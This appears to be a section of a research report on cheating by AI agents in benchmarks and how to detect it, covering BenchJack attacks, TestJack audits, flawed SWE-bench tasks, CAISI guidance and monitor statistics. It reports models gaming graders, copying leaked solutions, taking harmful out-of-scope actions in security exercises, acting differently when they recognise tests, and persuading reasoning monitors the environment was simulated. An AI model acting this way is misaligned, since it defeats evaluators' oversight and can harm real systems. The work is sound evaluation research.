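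BenchJack's attacks worked on at least 90% of the tasks in nine benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for a single attack. The April attack had only partly worked on OSWorld, but BenchJack's succeeded, so the success rate of a first attack on a benchmark is only a lower bound on its vulnerability. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but the number of flaws is a poor measure of a benchmark's vulnerability because most affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A shared environment and misplaced trust in the agent's output enabled the most attacks.

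These results show that published scores alone can't rule out cheating. They don't show that the scores are false, because BenchJack could study the scoring code and had the explicit aim of cheating, while most agents have neither that access nor that aim.

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent fix each benchmark, and nearly all the original attacks then failed. But when BenchJack looked for new attacks, only four of the repairs had reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. A lab that had only rerun the old attacks would have thought the other benchmarks were safe too. The four benchmarks that improved most had better isolation and more predictable scoring from the start. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were vulnerable, and none were in OSWorld or WebArena, a test of web browsing. In many of the others, the agent and the scorer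 ran together, which a patch to the code can't fix.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Coding benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the submitted code passes a fixed set of tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, checked 4,487 submissions that had passed. Their system audits each one as follows:

1. An agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
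2. It studies the submission and writes new tests for requirements that the code may violate.
3. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes and the submission fails.
4. A second agent compares the test with the task description and rejects it if it demands something the description didn't ask for.
5. If any test survives, the system counts the submission as refuted.

Step 3 is the correct-solution control, applied to every new test. Without it, a mistaken test could refute good code.

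| Benchmark | Submissions that had passed | Share refuted | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

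The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted submissions. Without it, the share would be about 19%. DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, so careful design evidently doesn't guarantee good coverage. A language model also makes the final decision about which tests are fair. People can rerun every test, but they may disagree about whether the task description required the behaviour it checks.

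A cheaper variant audits up to three submissions per task in depth and reruns the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. However, only 49.2% of the variant's refutations matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions, which lead to debatable tests that can each fail dozens of submissions. The variant is therefore useful for choosing which submissions to examine, but it shouldn't decide the result.

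### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's audits found the opposite error, in which tests could reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, each reviewed by three experts before the benchmark's release in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description.

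About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case it referred to the software's release notes in its reasoning, which suggests it had seen the solution or related material in training.

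OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A closer review by agents and researchers judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI's also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

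The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and prior knowledge of the solutions may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

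TestJack and OpenAI's audits correct different errors. TestJack examines only submissions that passed, so it can only lower a success rate, and 33.2% is not an estimate of the agents' true ability. The errors also affect comparisons between agents. When the checklist researchers added stronger tests, the rankings changed for 41% of the agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified, ddkang reports.

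To find an overly strict test, a lab needs several correct solutions written by people who haven't seen the tests. One correct solution is not enough as a control. The reference solution to a SWE-bench task, for example, passes the tests because the same developers wrote both.

### NIST's advice on agents that cheat

NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating in an evaluation as violating the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. Its AI centre, CAISI, distinguishes solution contamination, where an agent obtains information it wasn't supposed to have, from grader gaming, where the agent meets the scorer's criteria without doing the task.

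CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search of CAISI's old evaluation logs for cheating. Several language models read each transcript along with a rubric, examples and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI investigates cases with an average of at least 5. People checked every reported case of successful cheating and found few. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, for instance, GPT-5 succeeded three times by looking up solutions online, and o3 did so once. Failed attempts were much more common, and all 14 models in one comparison had tried to guess a secret answer. These are older models, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

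The advice in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* comes largely from these mistakes. Evaluators should review transcripts when they adopt a benchmark and again for each new model, which may cheat in new ways. They should begin with oversensitive reviewers, because people can discard a false alarm but never see a case that the reviewers missed. Disagreement between reviewers helps evaluators find vague rules.

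CAISI also advises evaluators to close loopholes, for example by running coding tasks offline, protecting the files used for scoring and adding checks hidden from the agent. The instructions should contain all the rules evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI had broken this principle itself by forbidding agents to look up additional details about a security flaw, although it considered reading the program's source code legitimate. Clearer rules reduced false alarms.

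Finally, benchmark developers should document what agents may use. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they had not, so the scores weren't comparable.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

With most tasks, someone has to decide whether a successful agent cheated. If a task has no legitimate solution, though, any success means cheating, a leak or a mistake in the task. NIST describes experiments in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested models on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

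Anthropic added such a task after its 2026 incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. Its earlier pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had included both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and an exercise with no intended solution within its scope. The new task is a deliberately misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope, so the right response is to stop and report that the task can't be solved.

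In this simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. The difference suggests progress, but a 30% failure rate is far too high for a lab to rely on the agent's restraint.

Such tasks are also risky, since unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board in the July attack on Hugging Face. A lab should therefore run this control sparingly and in its strictest sandbox.

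### What zero successes can show

Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks had no success in 120 attempts when both of their defences were in place. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

largest plausible rate = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For 120 attempts, this is 3.0%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, uses a slightly weaker standard and gives 2.5%. Either rate sounds low, but an agent may make 150 attempts in a search:

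| Attacks tried, none successful | Largest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 150 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 31% | Nearly 100% |
| 120 | 3.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 5% |

So even if an evaluator withstands 120 attacks, an agent could still be almost certain to defeat it in one night. The first row applies to Wong's harness, which rejected the one deliberate violation in its test. Repeating the same attack adds little evidence, because the formula assumes independent attempts. If the 120 episodes contained only four distinct attacks, *n* is closer to 4 and the largest plausible rate is 60%.

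The same calculation, in reverse, gives a lower bound on the detection rate of a detector that finds every planted case. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. The known incidents served as a control, but four detections out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The people who designed the scan also knew what these four looked like, so unknown incidents may be harder to find.

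### What a flag is worth

A monitor that reads every run also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest methods. Both rates are assumptions. Applied to the 1,601 methods of Chen and colleagues, of which 39 cheated, the monitor would flag about 35 cheats and 78 honest methods. It would miss about 4 cheats, and only 31% of its flags would be correct:

share of flags that are correct = *ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

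Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of methods that cheat. Because cheating is rare in this example, the false-alarm rate matters most. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 69%.

A second review also reduces false flags. If another monitor with the same rates and independent errors checks the 113 flagged methods, it will flag about 32 cheats and 4 honest methods again. Nearly 90% of the remaining flags are then correct, but missed cheats rise from 4 to 7.

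Once a lab knows both error rates, it can correct the monitor's count:

true share of cheats = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the monitor flags 7.1% of the methods, so the formula estimates the true share of cheating methods as (0.071 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2.4%. But if the real false-alarm rate is 6%, the true share is only 1.3%. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within 5 points takes about 140 planted cheats, and measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within 1 point takes about 1,800 honest runs. Kanke's ten planted defects were a useful first check but are too few for this correction.

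### New flaws and agents that notice the test

Scripted attacks test only for flaws that someone has already thought of, but an optimiser can find new ones, as the agents did in the weak-to-strong experiment. TestJack's evaluation supports this. Tests that another method generated before seeing any submissions caught 9.9% of the submissions that the full audit refuted. The cheaper TestJack variant, which learns from real submissions, caught 72.4%.

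An adaptive attacker such as BenchJack is therefore a better test than a fixed list. But its failure to break a benchmark shows only that one model with a limited budget found nothing. The attacker should be at least as capable as the agents the evaluator will score, and have similar computing time.

A capable agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it cheats in 30% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The lab will measure a cheating rate of 3%. Recognising a test can also make harmful behaviour more likely. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the replication's 30% figure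 to the real world.

The wording of a test also matters. In a small replication for a BlueDot course, OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task that asks for faster training. With one added sentence threatening disqualification, it cheated in three of ten. The replication used only one judge model and few runs, but a measured cheating rate clearly depends on the prompt as well as the model. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* records the organisation's recommendation to NIST that researchers develop methods to deal with models that notice they are being evaluated.

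Test recognition matters when a lab tests how an agent chooses to behave. A correct solution or a scripted cheat can't recognise a test, so these controls still show what the scorer accepts and what the harness blocks. Labs therefore have good reason to rely on barriers where possible, and on measured good behaviour only where no barrier exists.

An agent's words can influence the monitors that check it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on its recorded incidents. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning had persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

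### Checks during use

Calibration applies to a particular agent, harness and set of tasks. When any of these changes, the lab should repeat the controls. Some flaws will appear only during real work, so the lab also has to check the evaluator while it is in use.

One way to test the monitor is to mix planted cheats and unsolvable tasks into ordinary work without marking them. These controls are harder to recognise if they look like everything else, and their results provide a running estimate of the monitor's error rates. Another way is to audit a random sample of runs in full. If the lab audits 10% of runs and the audit always finds cheating, an agent that cheats in *k* runs gets caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one cheat, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Random audits are therefore better at detecting repeated cheating than a single decisive incident, so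 the lab should always audit the winning method in full.

New tests can also come from flaws found in real submissions. Changing the tests makes old and new scores hard to compare, but a lab that has kept the earlier submissions can rerun them on the new tests. The agents shouldn't see the new tests. Training the agents on a monitor's verdicts is also risky, because they may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat.

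Auditing important results seems affordable. Yao and colleagues compared the full TestJack audit with a cheaper variant on three benchmarks, and their figures for the variant imply that the full audit cost about $9 per submission. At that price, auditing all 150 attempts from a night's search would cost about $1,300, but auditing the three best would cost less than $30.
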